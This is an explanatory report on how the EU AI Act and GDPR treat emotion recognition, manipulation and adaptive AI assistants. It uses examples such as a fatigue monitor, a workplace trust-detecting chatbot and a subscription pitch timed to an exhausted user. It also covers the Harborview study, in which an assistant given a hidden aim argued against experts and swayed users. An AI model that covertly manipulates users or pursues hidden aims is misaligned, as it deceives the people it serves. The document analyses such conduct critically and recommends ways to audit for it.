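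The EU amended the Act in 2026 but kept this ban. In its July 2026 guidelines on transparency, the European Commission (2026) still treats it as in force. The additions to the list of banned practices that took effect on 2 December concern AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, as Jarovsky (2026) explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but counts as "high-risk", which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. The amendments postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). A separate duty to tell people that an emotion recognition system is observing them has applied since 2 August 2026.

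### A fatigue monitor, a stress sensor and a chatbot

A camera that watches a pilot's eyelids and suggests a break when they droop infers fatigue, so the ban does not apply. The European Commission gives almost the same example. The ban should also not apply if the cockpit software responded to fatigue by asking the pilot to confirm each automated recommendation. If the camera also estimated whether the pilot was anxious, that function would need to qualify under the safety exception.

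A call centre might analyse its employees' voices for stress so that an AI assistant can give struggling staff simpler advice. The Commission's examples clearly suggest that this is banned, even though the intention is kind. The Commission considers it illegal to measure employees' anxiety from their stress levels unless stress poses a specific danger, for instance where people handle dangerous machines or chemicals. The call centre could use such a system for an employee's own training, but only if the results are not shared with the personnel department and do not affect the person's job.

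The same company may analyse its customers' voices for anger. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) class this as high-risk but not prohibited. The difference reflects the employer's power over its staff, who can't easily refuse.

The third case is a workplace chatbot that infers trust from typed messages. If it uses only the wording, such as "are you sure?" or "great, I'll send that", the ban does not apply because text is not biometric data. If it also uses typing rhythm, the ban may apply, depending on whether trust counts as an emotion.

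It is unclear whether the EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition covers trust. Researchers usually define trust as an attitude, but the European Commission warns that calling an emotion an attitude does not avoid the ban. Its examples of prohibited systems include ones that detect boredom, interest and attention. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* supports a narrower reading, because the ban mentions only emotions, while the Act's general definition of emotion recognition also includes intentions. An employer who wants to avoid the risk should assume that a trust detector using gaze or heart rate is illegal.

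These distinctions do not closely match how much harm a system could do. A camera pointed at someone's eyes for a whole shift is intrusive even if it measures only fatigue. Inferring people's states from their messages needs no special equipment and can reach millions of people, yet the ban does not cover it.

### When does persuasion become illegal?

The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies in every setting and does not depend on biometric data, so it could cover the chatbot. It prohibits techniques that work below a person's awareness, or that are purposely manipulative or deceptive, if they distort behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can break this rule without intending to change anyone's behaviour. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

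The requirement of significant harm means the law doesn't cover many manipulative practices. Suppose a chatbot waits until a user's messages suggest exhaustion and then recommends an expensive subscription. The timing may be manipulative, but losing £20 is unlikely to count as significant harm. The case for a breach would be much stronger if the chatbot recommended a ruinous loan in the same way.

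A related ban covers systems that exploit people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic circumstances. Tiredness and stress are not listed, so an assistant that exploits an exhausted person would be banned only if it broke the general rule on manipulation or the person was also vulnerable for one of the listed reasons.

The Harborview assistant shows how hard the general rule would be to apply. It had a hidden aim, and most people who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. But the assistant's arguments were opinions that participants could weigh for themselves. If the city had been real, a regulator would have had to show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive and that rejecting the budget was likely to cause serious harm.

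### Health data and biometric data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies alongside the AI Act. It bars companies from processing certain kinds of personal data, including health data and biometric data used to identify a person, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

Data are biometric under the GDPR only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification, as the European Commission notes. The AI Act's definition has no such requirement. A wristband that estimates stress from heart rate therefore uses biometric data under the AI Act, but may not under the GDPR. Its readings could still be health data if they reveal something about the wearer's physical or mental condition.

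The fatigue monitor could raise the same issue, for example if months of recordings suggested that a pilot had a sleep disorder. The AI Act's exemption for fatigue would not permit the airline to keep those recordings or use them in a promotion decision. Messages typed to the chatbot are ordinary personal data until a user mentions something like an illness. The company still needs a legal basis for estimating users' trust from them, and has to tell users why it does so.

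The details of the law may depend on the date. In November 2025, the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, a package to cut businesses' compliance costs that includes changes to the GDPR (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

### Should an assistant adapt without asking each time?

The best argument for doing so is that people often can't tell when they need help. Someone who trusts an AI too much sees no reason to ask for a counter-argument, and the sleep-deprived sonar operators described earlier became worse at judging whether they were right. Asking before every change would also interrupt the work, and a tired person might refuse help they would have wanted when rested.

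A doctor could instead agree at the start of a shift that the assistant should slow down when it detects signs of careless acceptance. The assistant would then serve a goal the doctor had chosen, as an alarm clock does. Patients also have a stake, since the doctor's mistakes can harm them and they never agreed to the doctor's over-reliance. Leaving everyone with the same assistant isn't neutral either, because even the plain one in Harborview strongly influenced its users.

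The best argument against secretly adapting advice to a user's inferred state is that it interferes with the user's ability to weigh evidence. Suppose an AI is right in 80% of cases, and doctors believe it adds a counter-argument only when its confidence is low. If it actually adds one whenever a doctor's trust is high, its advice is still right 80% of the time, but the doctors will take the counter-argument as a sign of low confidence and may reject good advice.

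This objection applies even if the designer means well and the estimate of trust is accurate. In practice the estimate will often be wrong. It is also useful to people other than the designer. A manager could use it to rank staff, or a sales team could use it to find customers who don't check what they are told.

The argument for adaptation holds only if the user understands the rule and has accepted it in advance, and if adapting to the person is necessary. In the puzzle experiments on personalised assistance, a single design that withheld doubtful recommendations seemed to do at least as well as a personalised one. Where that is true, adaptation has little benefit to justify the loss of privacy.

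### Disclosure, consent, control and processing on the device

Disclosure helps only if it tells people how the assistant is trying to influence them. Participants in Harborview's contextualised groups knew that the assistant would use their occupation and hobbies. No participants knew that it had been instructed to argue against the experts, and Yazan and colleagues did not tell them afterwards. A notice about tailoring would not have protected participants from the plain assistant, which was at least as persuasive as the contextualised one.

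The AI Act's disclosure duty has a similar weakness. According to the European Commission, people must be told that an emotion recognition system is operating by the time they first encounter it, but the Act does not require telling them why it is being used. Data protection law may require more. For an adaptive assistant, a useful notice would state both the rule and its aim, for example: "If you accept ten recommendations in a row without opening the evidence, you will see an argument against the next one." No experiment covered here tests whether the counter-argument would still work after people had read such a notice.

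Consent is weakest when an employer asks for it, because an employee may fear the consequences of refusing. Consent also can't make a banned emotion-inference system legal, because that ban, unlike the new one on AI-generated intimate images, has no exception for consent. For systems that are allowed, the European Commission points out that employers must also consult workers or their representatives, who can refuse more safely than one person can.

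User control protects people who notice a problem, because they could correct a mistaken estimate ("I accepted those because I had already reached the same answer") or switch the adaptation off. But people who trust the AI too much have the least reason to keep a feature that slows them down. Keeping it on by default would help, and some jobs may justify removing the option to turn it off. For example, an exhausted pilot should probably not be able to disable an airline's fatigue monitor if it is meant to protect passengers.

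Processing data on the user's own device keeps recordings away from employers and advertisers, which deals with much of the privacy problem. It does not prevent manipulation, because software on a phone can estimate that its owner is tired and choose a sales pitch without sending anything to a server. It also does not exempt a system from the AI Act. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* list a smartwatch that tracks its wearer's mood as an example of a high-risk system, even if only the wearer sees the result.

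None of these remedies shows whether an assistant is meant to improve decisions or to increase acceptance. An auditor could find out by testing it with simulated users who have low or high trust, giving it advice known to be right or wrong, and recording what it shows them. Yazan and colleagues recommend that audits also include untailored assistants and measure people's decisions, because in their experiment the assistant's style changed what people said about the experts but had no detectable effect on what they decided.
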